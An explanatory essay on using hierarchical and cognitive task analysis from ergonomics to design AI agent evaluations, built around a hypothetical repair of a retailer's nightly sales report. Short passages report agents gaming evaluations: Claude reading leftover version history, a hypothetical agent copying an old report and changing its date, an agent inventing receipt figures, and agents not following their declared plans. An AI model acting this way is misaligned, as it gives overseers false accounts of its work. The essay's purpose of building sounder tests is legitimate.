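# Building evaluations of AI agents with task analysis methods from ergonomics

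## Task analysis and agent evaluations: the background

Task analysis is a family of methods for describing what a piece of work requires and where it can fail. Ergonomists, who study how people work with machines and with one another, have used it since the 1950s to plan training, design equipment and trace the causes of error. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools to act in an environment. It reads files, runs commands or fills in forms, checks the result, and acts again. Ergonomists and people who build tests for agents both need to say what a job requires before they can say whether a person or an agent can do it.

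In a hypothetical example, a retailer's data system compiles a sales report every night, and one morning the report is missing. An agent receives a short request to restore it. The agent has never seen this system and has to work from the code, the logs, the data tables and whatever notes the staff have left.

### What an agent evaluation consists of

An evaluation of an agent has five parts. The task sets the agent's goal and limits. The environment is where the agent acts, in this case a copy of the retailer's broken system. The tools are what it acts with, such as a command line or a database query. A grader judges the agent's output, and the score summarises the judgements over many attempts.

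*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A trial is one attempt at a task, a transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. For example, the transcript may include an agent's claim that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The harness is the software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, which is easy to forget when a leaderboard lists only model names.

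Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do digital work, write the judgement as a function:

$$S_t = V(T, E_0, \tau_{0:t}, E_t, O_t)$$

Here $V$ is the check, $T$ the task, $E_0$ the environment at the start, $\tau_{0:t}$ the observable sequence of actions and feedback up to time $t$, $E_t$ the environment at that time, and $O_t$ what the agent has produced so far. For the sales report, $E_0$ is the broken system, $\tau$ the log of commands, $E_t$ the system afterwards and $O_t$ the new report. A grader doesn't have to use all of these. CRMArena, one of the benchmarks in the survey, has agents query a customer database but scores only the answer they submit. WorkBench compares five databases with the correct end state and counts the unwanted changes. An agent that restores the report but deletes last month's sales will pass any grader that checks only the report.

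The grader can be a program, another model with a rubric, or a person. Programs are cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid answers that their developers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the listed answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the faults and moved to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the grader.

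Agents also behave differently from one trial to the next, so the score depends on how the evaluator combines the results of repeated trials. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of trials and gets three independent attempts. The chance of at least one success, written pass@3, is $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, written pass^3, is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. The lower number is more relevant to the retailer, who needs a report every morning.

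### Where the tasks come from

Evaluators usually collect tasks from existing records, ask experts to write them, or generate them by program.

Records of real work supply the most authentic material. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and SpreadsheetBench takes requests from user forums. Anthropic similarly recommends that product teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which they can find in the bug tracker and the support queue. But records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. People quickly complain about a missing sales report, but they may never notice that a report's totals are 2% too low, in which case the error never becomes a test.

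Experts can fill such gaps on purpose. GDPval, for instance, consists of work assignments written by members of the occupations it covers. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks, of which 85 were adapted from existing tasks and 106 were written from scratch. Of these, 148 require reliable execution of known procedures, and the other 43 also require the agent to form a strategy from evidence. People independently solved the tasks from start to finish, and their solutions supplied candidate evidence for a graph of the facts on which later steps depend. Such a graph is fairly close to a task analysis, but this one was made after the tasks were chosen, so it did not guide the choice.

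In *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a manual from the US research organisation MITRE, Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020) warn interviewers that practitioners may find it hard to describe the thinking in their own work. For example, someone who has repaired nightly reports for ten years might write a good task about an expired password but leave out their quick check of yesterday's row count, because it no longer feels like a step.

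A program can easily generate many variants of a task. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone applications, does this by changing the tasks' parameters. But the tasks vary only in the ways the template's writer thought to allow. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, starts from statistics on what people use their devices for. Its designers sorted these uses into six domains, including study, entertainment and system management, and derived tasks from common situations in each. They started with a report on mobile phones, removed payments and added office work. That is a rough basis for desktop use, but at least the tasks are based on more than the designers' own ideas.

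Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between control and realism across the range of task sources. Tasks written by experts specify their requirements most exactly, while tasks that reproduce a professional's whole workspace come closest to a real assignment but take more work to build and check. Another problem affects tasks from every source. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which sorts existing benchmark tasks by the kind of work they involve, notes that benchmarks often specify a task without the activities needed to complete it, so the researchers had to work those out afterward. An evaluator who began with a task analysis would have the activities before writing the first task.

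### From motion study to cognitive work

The systematic study of tasks began with manual labour. Frank Gilbreth's motion study of 1911 broke jobs such as bricklaying into separate movements to remove the wasted ones. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, recounts how this approach became inadequate in the 1950s. Automation reduced physical effort and increased the mental effort of watching and controlling complicated machinery. A list of hand movements explains little about the work of an operator who watches dials for an hour and then makes one decision.

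Robert Miller's *A Method For Man-machine Task Analysis* (1953), a report for a US Air Force laboratory, treated the operator as a link between the machine's inputs and outputs. The analyst listed what the operator had to tell apart on the displays and what responses the operator had to make with the controls. The method also allowed for decisions, memory, anticipation and what Miller called "characteristic malpractices", the typical ways of doing the job wrong. Miller wrote the report for specialists who planned training.

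Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) followed in 1967, when John Annett and Keith Duncan developed it for training operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Unlike earlier methods, it starts from goals rather than a list of activities. In complex work, people reach the same goal in different ways depending on circumstances, so a list of actions can mislead. HTA breaks a goal into subgoals, with plans for when the worker pursues each one. Its unit is the operation, which consists of a goal, the input that activates the goal, the action, and the feedback that shows the worker has reached the goal. Annett traces the idea to a 1960 psychological theory by George Miller (a different Miller), Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, whose standard example was a person hammering a nail. The person checks whether the nail is flush with the wood, strikes it if it is not, and repeats this until it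 is.

An operation in hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is much like a test item. Its goal corresponds to the task, its input to the starting state of the environment, and its feedback to something a grader could check. The agent has to supply the action. The match is imperfect, since feedback in HTA is meant to guide the worker, and a grader often has to check things the worker cannot see. Still, this similarity is the main reason to think that a method for training plant operators might also work for testing agents.

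HTA also took over an argument about error from the engineering psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, the variance of the total error is the sum of the component variances:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots$$

Suppose two components have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The total variance is 10. Halving the larger error reduces it to 3.25, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to 9.25. It is therefore more effective to look for the largest source of failure and leave the small ones alone. Annett accordingly distinguishes description, which lists what people do, from analysis, which looks for the places where performance goes wrong and proposes a remedy. An evaluator of agents can borrow the search for weak points, but should be wary of the arithmetic because agents' mistakes compound.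 If an agent misidentifies early on which table feeds the sales report, every later step inherits the error, and the errors are no longer uncorrelated.

The method soon spread beyond training, and Stanton (2006) remarks in *Hierarchical task analysis* that its pioneers could not have foreseen how far it would go. Meanwhile, two other traditions had developed for studying the mental side of work. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) uses interviews and observation to identify the cues and judgements experts use. Cognitive work analysis (CWA), which came from Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, describes the purposes and constraints of a work environment instead of one way of doing the task. Dominguez and colleagues link the rise of this field to disasters such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces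 its roots to European studies of people and machines during the decade before the accident. Sanderson also notes that, by convention, CWA refers to Rasmussen's approach and CTA to the other ways of analysing cognitive work.

People disagree about how much the distinction matters, and the question is important for agents in unfamiliar environments. *Task Analysis, Cognitive Task Analysis, Cognitive Work Analysis* (Vicente, 1995) argues that traditional task analysis and cognitive task analysis (CTA) cannot deal with demands nobody anticipated, but that cognitive work analysis (CWA) can, because it maps the constraints any solution must satisfy. Vicente later wrote a standard textbook on CWA, so this is an advocate's view. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) can deal with surprises the analyst is able to imagine, because its plans can contain conditions ("if the source file is late, wait; if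 it is corrupt, request another"), and Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should. Vicente's objection seems right for surprises the analyst cannot imagine, and how an agent handles those is a large part of what a test in a new environment is meant to measure.

The table adds a fourth method, goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), which derives information requirements from goals and decisions. An information requirement is something a worker must perceive, understand or foresee to make a decision the goal depends on. GDTA is strictly one of the CTA methods, but its output differs enough from an interview record that it has its own row. The last column is a proposal, because ergonomists devised none of these methods to test AI agents.

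| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Part of an evaluation it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA | Manuals, observation, expert interviews, performance and accident records | A hierarchy of goals and operations, with plans | The set of tasks to choose from; checkpoints for the grader |
| GDTA | Interviews about workflows in varied scenarios | Goals, the decisions each one needs, and the information requirements of each decision | The facts the environment must contain and the tools must reach |
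| CTA | Interviews with practitioners about hard cases | Cues, strategies, and errors typical of novices | Realistic sources of difficulty; rubric items for judgement |
| CWA | Documents, interviews, walkthroughs, observation of the workplace | A model of purposes, functions, resources and constraints | The design of the environment and the ways it may vary |

The methods take very different amounts of time. Dominguez and colleagues allow half an hour to two hours for a single CTA interview, usually with three or four practitioners. They allow about a month for a full GDTA, and three months to a year for several researchers to complete a CWA of a complex domain.

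### Open-ended competence and four kinds of novelty

Open-ended competence is the ability to reach a goal when nobody has laid out in advance the steps, the relevant objects or the situations that may arise. Xu and colleagues call the matching property of the work "work openness". It ranges from requests that specify every object, interface, rule and person that matters to requests that leave the agent to discover them while it acts. Openness is distinct from difficulty. A hard calculation on a supplied table is closed work, while finding out which of forty tables feeds the sales report is open work and may be easy. Openness also does not determine when the job ends, which Xu and colleagues treat separately as persistence. The retailer's request is open, but the job ends once the report is back.

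One task cannot establish this competence. An agent might restore one report only because the retailer's system resembles something in its training data. The evaluator therefore has to vary the environment and know what is new about each version.

Researchers in "open-world" learning have studied novelty, mostly in games and other small simulated worlds. *NovelCraft* (2022) defines novelty relative to an agent's experience of an environment, so the same object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) formally defines novelty as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}', \mathcal{F}', \mathcal{S}', \mathcal{O}' \rangle$ of entities, predicates (properties and relations), states and operators (possible actions) that lie outside what the agent knows. The definition also requires that the agent can still form a plan, but that the plan fails in execution because the agent's knowledge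 is incomplete.

Definitions of this kind suit an agent whose whole experience the experimenter controls, but nobody can list everything a large language model was trained on. An evaluator can still control how one version of a test differs from another, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of difference. These are working categories for test design, not an established taxonomy.

- New surface: names and formats change while the structure stays. The table "sales_daily" becomes "rev_d", and the old procedure still works.
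- New layout: the parts connect differently. The report draws on three databases instead of one, and the logs sit on another machine.
- New rules: the same action has a different effect or needs a different permission. Rerunning the nightly job adds the day's sales a second time instead of replacing them.
- New goal: the conditions for being finished change. The finance director wants to know which past reports contain the same fault, and a fresh report is no help.

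*NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for training agents, provides clear cases of new rules because the experimenter can change how doors, keys or lava behave at a chosen point in training. The tuple in *RAPid-Learn* can represent new layouts and new rules but not a new goal.

*NovelGym* (2024), a toolkit for building such tests, also points out that a novel feature may be irrelevant to the agent, which then has no need to adapt. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, guards against this. Each trial presents a series of normal tasks and then a series of novel ones, and the designers choose the pairs so that the path to the solution has to change. This filter is sensible for changes to layout, rules and goals, but wrong for surface novelty, where the solution should stay the same and the evaluator wants to learn whether the agent's performance does too.

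*NovPhy* also separates detecting novelty from adapting to it, and gives priority to adapting on the ground that completing the task matters more than noticing that something is new. That is reasonable in a game, but detection deserves more weight in the retailer's system, because an agent that discovers the new rule about reruns by doing a rerun has already doubled the day's sales figures.

### Coverage, difficulty calibration and resistance to shortcuts

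To claim that task analysis would improve agent evaluations, we need to say what makes one evaluation better than another. We can compare them by three standards.

Coverage is the share of the work described in a given analysis or taxonomy that a benchmark's tasks test. Fifty versions of the sales-report task in which the cause is always an expired password cover only one kind of repair, however much they differ otherwise. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* maps benchmark tasks to the domains and skills in O\*NET, the US database of occupations, and shows that current benchmarks lean towards programming. A different taxonomy would give different shares, so a coverage figure without a named taxonomy means very little.

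Difficulty calibration means showing that tasks labelled harder are harder for the systems under test, and by how much. Suppose a designer labels the sales-report task "easy" when the log has a hundred lines and "hard" when it has a million. If agents search both logs with one command and pass equally often, the labels only reflect how tedious the designer thought the task was. The time people need to complete a task could be a better scale, and the research organisation METR bases its "time horizons" on it. A low pass rate doesn't prove that a task is hard, because the task may be broken. According to Anthropic, that is the usual explanation when a frontier model fails every one of many trials.

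A shortcut is a way to pass an evaluation that does not require the competence the score is meant to show. For example, if a grader checks only for a file with today's date, an agent could pass by copying the previous night's sales report and changing the date. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left in the environment. A less clear case is a flight-booking task from the benchmark τ²-bench, in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though Anthropic judged that it had found the customer a better solution. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the score was meant to measure, which the evaluator has to decide before the first trial.

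## Breaking the work into goals, subgoals and plans

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) also starts with deciding what the analysis is for, which is the first of the seven steps Annett describes. The purpose determines whom the analyst talks to, how much detail to record and what would count as a useful result. For instance, a training manual for newcomers needs instructions for every small act, but a comparison of two control panels does not.

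The evaluator's purpose is to produce a score that supports a particular claim about what an agent can do. The retailer's claim might be that an agent that passes can restore a failed nightly report in a data system it has never seen, with correct figures and without damage to other data. Each part of this claim adds work. The evaluator has to build more than one system so that the agent can be tested on an unfamiliar one, give the grader its own reliable record of the day's sales to check the figures, and compare the rest of the database before and after to detect damage. A smaller claim, such as that the agent can diagnose a failed job for an engineer to repair, would take much less work to test because the evaluator wouldn't have to analyse the repair at all. Watts and Monk, who write about technology for collaborative work, similarly describe the analyst breaking down the central goals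 and leaving those outside the area of interest as they are.

### Agreeing on goals and gathering evidence

In Annett's next step, the analyst gets the people with a stake in the work to agree on its goals. For each goal, the analyst asks them what evidence would show that somebody has reached it and what would follow if nobody did. An evaluator can use the first answer as a draft of the grader and the second as an estimate of how serious failure would be.

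The retailer's staff may well disagree. The finance director might want exact figures even if they come late, the warehouse manager might want rough figures by eight o'clock, and the database administrator might want nobody to touch the live tables. An agent that delivers provisional totals at ten to eight would satisfy only the warehouse manager. Annett wants the analyst to help settle such conflicts without imposing an answer. If people can't say what evidence would show success, Annett concludes that they are unclear about what the system is for and that the whole analysis is in doubt. Someone who writes a benchmark task alone doesn't hear these disagreements, so the grader may enforce one person's preference.

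Then the analyst chooses sources of information. Interviews with experts are often the best start, particularly if they focus on failures. Watching people work adds less than one might expect, because the rare events that matter most may not happen while the analyst is there. Annett also recalls a case in which skilled operators could not say what cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked some sources of information showed that one operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product. An evaluator can easily run a similar test on an agent by removing a log or table from a copy of the system and repeating the trial.

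### Operations, plans and the first draft of the tree

The analyst uses this material to draft the tree, one operation at a time. For the operation of checking the repaired sales report, the input is a new report, the action is to compare its totals with the till records, and the feedback is whether the totals agree.

Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" instead of "achieve state x". For example, "restart the job" sounds complete as soon as the command has run. Feedback may also arrive late. In a chemical plant, an operator who lowers the temperature of a vessel may learn the effect on the product only from a later laboratory test. An agent that repairs a nightly job at noon may not find out whether the repair worked until the job runs at two in the morning. The evaluator has to decide whether the agent can run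 the job early or move the system's clock forward. If the agent can do neither, it has to stop without knowing whether it has succeeded, and the evaluator should have chosen that deliberately.

A plan gives the order of the operations and the conditions that start and end each one. Annett and colleagues write the basic types with four symbols:

- Sequence (>): do one operation, then the next.
- Selection (/): do one or the other, depending on circumstances.
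- Parallel (+): keep two or more going at once. In Annett's example of a naval team, some members continue to scan for submarines while others classify the contacts they already have.
- Any order (:): do all of them, in whatever order is convenient.

The parallel type is easy to overlook in computer work. If the tills keep sending sales during the repair, the agent must protect the new data while it fixes the old. An agent that issues one command at a time has to switch between the two tasks.

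Plans also cover goals that matter only sometimes, which Annett calls latent goals. In an analysis of a supermarket checkout, for example, cleaning the conveyor becomes an active goal only after a spillage. One of the retailer's latent goals is to warn the finance director if earlier reports were wrong too. A test in which only last night's report failed cannot show whether an agent would do this.

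Analysts often leave out the plans. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) cites a survey of some 90 task analyses from the defence and nuclear industries. Half of the military reports included an HTA, but only a minority had worked out plans. Most of the nuclear analyses included plans. Without its plan, the retailer's tree would be a checklist, and neither an agent nor a grader could use it to find out what should happen when the figures turn out wrong.

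The overall goal, numbered 0 in the usual notation, is to restore the nightly report. It has five subgoals. The table gives illustrative values for $p$, the chance that an agent fails at an operation after reaching it, and $c$, the severity of that failure on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Subgoal | State of affairs that shows success | $p$ | $c$ | $p \times c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the report should contain | The agent has a list of stores, dates and definitions that finance would accept | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 |
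| 2. Find the fault | The agent knows a cause that accounts for the missing report | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3. Repair it | The missing report exists, and the next one will arrive without help | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4. Check the figures against the source | The totals match the till records, or the agent can explain the difference | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 5. Hand over | Finance has the report and an account of what changed | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |

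The plan is to do 1 and 2 in any order, then 3, then 4. If the agent finds a difference in 4 that it can't explain, it returns to 2. Otherwise it goes on to 5. The $p$ of 0.40 for operation 4 is the chance that the agent skips the check or accepts figures it should have rejected. Finding an unexplained difference doesn't count as a failure, since an agent that finds one has done the check properly.

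Annett's logical test for a draft like this is that the subgoals must be mutually exclusive and together make up the whole goal. Both conditions matter for scoring. For example, if subgoal 3, "repair it", also required correct figures, an agent with a wrong total would fail both 3 and 4, and the grader would count one mistake twice. So subgoal 3 requires only that the report exists and will keep arriving, and subgoal 4 covers the numbers.

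Showing that nothing is missing is harder. For example, none of the five subgoals covers protecting the retailer's other data. Annett's answer is that a goal can be broken down both into subgoals along a route, as in the table, and into separate criteria that the end state must meet, such as reaching a destination with little effort and no injury. "No damage to other data" is a criterion for goal 0 and applies throughout, so an evaluator who copied only the five subgoals into a grader would leave it out.

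The fifth step is to take the draft back to the people who know the work, who may then realise that events don't always follow the usual course. Suppose a bookkeeper points out that refunds reach the central system a day late, so the totals never match exactly on the first morning. A grader that required an exact match would fail every honest agent, so subgoal 4 allows a difference that the agent can explain. The analyst revises the draft and checks it with the staff again until they find no more mistakes or omissions.

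### When to stop dividing

An analyst could keep dividing operations forever. The usual stop rule is to divide an operation no further once the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, $p \times c$, is acceptably low. Annett's sixth step uses the same product to pick out the operations that deserve attention.

The costs of failure need as much thought as the probabilities. Operation 4 gets a 10 because wrong figures look just like right ones, and somebody will use them to order stock. A failed repair gets only a 4 because everyone can see that there is still no report. With a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator leaves operations 1, 3 and 5 whole and divides 2 and 4. In the next table, each part has the same cost of failure as the whole operation.

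| Part | State of affairs that shows success | $p$ | $p \times c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Locate the failed stage | The agent knows which stage of the nightly job went wrong first | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 Identify the cause | It knows what made that stage fail | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 2.3 Establish the extent | It knows which other nights and reports the same cause affected | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4.1 Find a trustworthy source | It has sales figures that the fault could not have changed | 0.20 | 2.0 |
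| 4.2 Compare the report with that source | It knows every store and date on which the two disagree | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 4.3 Account for the differences | It has an explanation for each one that finance would accept | 0.12 | 1.2 |

In both plans, the agent does the parts in order, except that it returns to 2 if it finds an unexplained difference in 4.3. If the parts fail independently, their probabilities combine to give the original failure probabilities: $1 - 0.95 \times 0.82 \times 0.90$ is about 0.30, and $1 - 0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.88$ is about 0.40.

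Four of the six products are still above the threshold, and that is partly a matter of arithmetic. The chance of failing somewhere can't be greater than the sum of the chances of failing at each part. If every part has the same cost $c$ as the whole, then

$$\sum_i p_i c \geq p c.$$

Operation 4 starts at 4.0, so an evaluator would have to divide it into at least eight parts to get every part down to 0.5. Dividing an operation shows where the risk is but doesn't reduce it. Ergonomists reduce it afterwards, through training or better equipment, but an evaluator only wants to measure it.

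Annett mentions another reason to stop that suits evaluators better, which is that the analyst has found the source of the error and can propose a remedy. An evaluator designs a test instead of a remedy, and so can reasonably stop once each part describes a failure that the environment can provoke and the grader can detect. The six parts above are at about that level. Going further into 2.2 would probably mean listing causes, such as a late file, an expired password or a full disk. That list would need an entry for "something else" to be complete, and in an unfamiliar system the causes it doesn't name may matter most.

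The results also depend on the agent. Annett notes that performance depends on the operator as well as the system, so an analysis for complete novices needs more detail than one for experienced staff. Suppose a stronger model reduces the failure rate at operation 2 from 0.30 to 0.08. The product of failure rate and cost falls to 0.4, and the operation no longer needs dividing under the rule. Two evaluators who ran their pilot trials with different models could therefore draw different trees of the same work. They can guard against this by estimating $p$ from the weakest agent in the comparison and keeping the tree fixed until the comparison is over. The costs are more stable because they depend on the retailer.

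Small errors in the estimates can matter too. Operation 1 has a cost of 8, so it crosses the threshold when its failure rate exceeds 6.25%. A pilot of 40 trials would on average produce two failures at a true rate of 5% and about three at 7%, so it can't reliably distinguish the two rates. When a product is this close to the threshold, it is safer to divide the operation.

The seventh step is to form hypotheses about why people fail and, if possible, to test them. HTA does not supply a list of causes or cures. For part 4.1, one hypothesis is that agents check the report against the same summary table the job used to build it, so the two agree even when both are wrong. The evaluator can prepare two versions of the system, one with an intact summary table and one with a table missing 2% of its rows. If the hypothesis is right, agents will do well on the first version and accept false totals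 on the second. Annett regrets that ergonomists rarely, if ever, report such tests. Evaluators of agents have less reason to skip them, because they can repeat a trial many times from the same starting point.

### States of affairs and lists of actions

Annett recommends stating a goal as a specific state of affairs. The goal of operation 3 would then be that the missing report exists and the next one will arrive without help, rather than a list of actions such as opening the scheduler, finding the failed job, correcting the error, running the job again and opening the report.

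Suppose an agent ignores the scheduler, writes a query that builds the missing report directly from the till records, and then corrects a configuration file so that the job will run tonight. A grader that follows the list rejects this work at the first item, because the list allows only the routes its writer had in mind. A grader that checks the state accepts any route that produces the right final state, including a repair nobody at the retailer had thought of. In the notation of the previous section, the list is a condition on the agent's actions $\tau_{0:t}$, and the state is a condition on the final environment $E_t$.

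This matters even more when the evaluator varies the environment. If a version of the retailer's system has no central scheduler, the action "open the scheduler" no longer applies, but the state still does, and the grader needs only a new address for the report. With a list of actions, somebody would have to solve each version first and then rewrite the list to match.

Defining goals as states has weaknesses too, because an agent can reach the right state by a bad route that nobody foresaw. An agent could satisfy "the missing report exists" by typing the figures in by hand and leaving the job broken, so the tree also requires the next report to arrive. Some rules restrict the route itself. If the agent must not read customers' payment details, the final state of the database may not show that it did, so the grader has to look at the transcript.

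Some goals are states of knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. An agent might delete the nightly job, rebuild it and get a perfect report without ever learning what was wrong. Whether it has failed at operation 2 depends on the original claim. If the claim is only that agents can restore reports, the grader should pass the agent, since finding the fault is just the usual way to restore a report. If the claim includes diagnosis, the grader needs evidence of it, such as a handover note stating the cause.

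### Does a tree of human work fit an agent?

One objection to the retailer's tree is that it comes from interviews with people, so it may not describe how agents would do the job. Agents read faster and write code more readily than most office workers, and they may organise the work quite differently.

In principle, HTA does not require a human worker. Annett writes that the idea of an operation applies equally to people and machines, and *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) mentions earlier uses of HTA with industrial and service robots. But a robot on a production line follows a procedure that engineers gave it, so its example is little evidence of how well HTA works for agents that choose their own procedures.

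In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They hired three qualified people for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands. The people could use any software they liked. The 48 human recordings averaged 981 actions each, and the 64 agent recordings averaged 34.

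To compare such different records, the researchers wrote a program that splits each recording where the screen changes sharply. A language model then merges the pieces that belong together, labels each with a goal, and builds a hierarchy from the bottom up. A model then matches one worker's steps to another's, and a person corrects the matches. The result resembles an HTA without its plans.

At the top level, people and agents worked in fairly similar ways. The paper is inconsistent about how many steps they shared overall, giving 83.0% in the main text but 74.6% for all person-agent pairs in the detailed results. The detailed figure rises to 84.4% when agents that reached the end of the task are compared with people who worked without AI. Pairs of people matched on 83.5% of steps, so on this measure these agents resembled people about as much as people resembled each other. The matched steps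 were almost always in the same order.

The results differ one level further down, where agents shared 34.9% of the finer steps with people who used programs for the job and only 7.1% with people who didn't. Agents used code for nearly everything, including design, while people moved between spreadsheets, slide editors and other visual tools. Two people with different tools might also agree rarely at this level, so it would help to know how often they do.

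These numbers are a reason to end the tree above the level of tools. Annett notes that designers sometimes stop at a level that does not depend on any particular device, so that they can leave the choice of equipment open. The same rule would help an evaluator. "Find sales figures that the fault could not have changed" applies to both a bookkeeper using a spreadsheet and an agent querying a database, but "filter the spreadsheet by date" applies only to the bookkeeper. Judging by the evidence from Wang and colleagues, an evaluator who specifies tools will describe a way of working that most agents don't use.

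The high match at the top level is weaker evidence of similar work than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that the program's labels often just restated the user's instruction, and since everyone received the same instructions, some agreement was bound to appear. In one task, an agent couldn't read some scanned receipts and made up the numbers, but the program still labeled that step as creating a script to extract data from the receipts. A person who had read the receipts would have matched that label, even though the agent never did the step. The agents' success rates were also 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the people's, so the similar outlines didn't mean that they had done similar work.

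Agreement also fell as the tasks became more open-ended. It was 90.0% in engineering and 88.0% in computation, but 80.3% in writing and 72.1% in design, where it was not significantly above the study's chance level of 50%. In design, people browsed templates and adjusted elements on a canvas, while agents concentrated on steps such as building a web page in code. Writing and design had only two tasks each, so their figures are rough. Even so, the pattern is worrying, because the tree is least reliable for the kind of work that open-ended evaluations are meant to cover. It may be more reliable for the retailer's example, since repairing a data system is closer to engineering.

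People also differ in how they work. The steps of people who handed a whole task to an AI tool matched those of people working without AI only 40.3% of the time. A task tree based on interviews from a few years ago may therefore no longer describe how the retailer's own staff work.

An agent's plan may resemble a person's without being good. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, scored planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites. They turned experts' notes on the essential points of each task into short human plans, averaging about three subgoals. Their main model, GPT-5 nano, wrote plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal notation that specifies each action's preconditions and effects.

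When the model planned in ordinary language, 60.6% of the human steps had a direct match in its plans. It rarely left a step out (4.2%) but often split one into several (29.5%). With PDDL, direct matches rose to 67.7%. To test execution alone, the researchers gave the model the human plans. It completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Since the human plans were supposed to be right, most of the difficulty lay in carrying them out. An evaluator could do the same with the sales report by giving some agents the five subgoals and others only the original request.

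When the first attempt failed, the model could revise its plan once. The revised plans were less like the human ones, with direct matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL. Yet the model completed more of its subgoals and succeeded at more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues take this to mean that a plan made after exploring a site is easier to execute. The model also had a second try, which would help by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that departing from the human plan caused the improvement. Still, a grader that rewarded resemblance to the human plan would have scored the revised plans lower, even though the model did better with them.

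The percentages are already out of date, because GPT-5 nano was a small model from 2025 and current agents are far more capable. GPT-5 nano also judged whether it had completed each subgoal, and it agreed with the researchers in 41 of the 50 cases they checked. If it is right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all three subgoals in an average human plan correctly only about 55% of the time. The lesson about resemblance is more likely to last than the exact rates.

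There is also some evidence that task decompositions written by people help agents. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave language models a hierarchical task network, a structure long used in automated planning that breaks an abstract task into an ordered list of subtasks. In their system, a task can carry a condition to verify before the agent moves on, much like the feedback in an HTA operation. Networks written by people improved performance on all four test problems, and with them models of 20 or 70 billion parameters could beat a 120-billion-parameter model that had none. Networks written by a language model helped less. However, these problems had known procedures, and the system gave the agent the structure. Doing the same with the sales report would give away part of the answer. The evaluator should use the tree to build the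 test and the grader, and normally show the agent only the request.

Hsiao and colleagues also state when decomposition should help. It does so if the chance of completing the whole task in one go is lower than the product of the chances of completing the subtasks:

$$P(\text{full task}) < \prod_j P(\kappa_j)$$

Here $\kappa_j$ is the $j$th subtask. An evaluator can use the same comparison to diagnose failures by starting agents at each subgoal with all earlier work done correctly. With the illustrative numbers, the product is $0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.95$, or about 34%. If agents succeed in only 20% of complete runs, some failures come from mistakes in deciding what to do next or in carrying results from one subgoal to another. The comparison is rough because the plan lets an agent return to operation 2 and try again, which could raise the success rate of complete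 runs above 34%.

The objection is strongest against the plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three small or mid-sized models write a plan and then work freely on tasks from four benchmarks. A program checked whether the agent carried out its steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark. For plans of more than ten steps, the pass rate was no higher than 33% for any combination of model and benchmark. A grader therefore can't treat an agent's stated plan as a record of what it did.

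The most effective kind of plan also varied by task. Breaking the task into subgoals worked best on software repairs, but on simulated household tasks the best method was to make several complete plans, carry out each one and keep the most promising result. Oota and colleagues could not score that method for order, because the candidate plans are alternatives to one another. An agent at the retailer could do the same by making three copies of the data system, trying a different repair in each and keeping the one whose totals match the tills. This could reach every state that the claim requires, even though no engineer would describe the job that way in an interview and it breaks the plan of finding the fault before repairing it.

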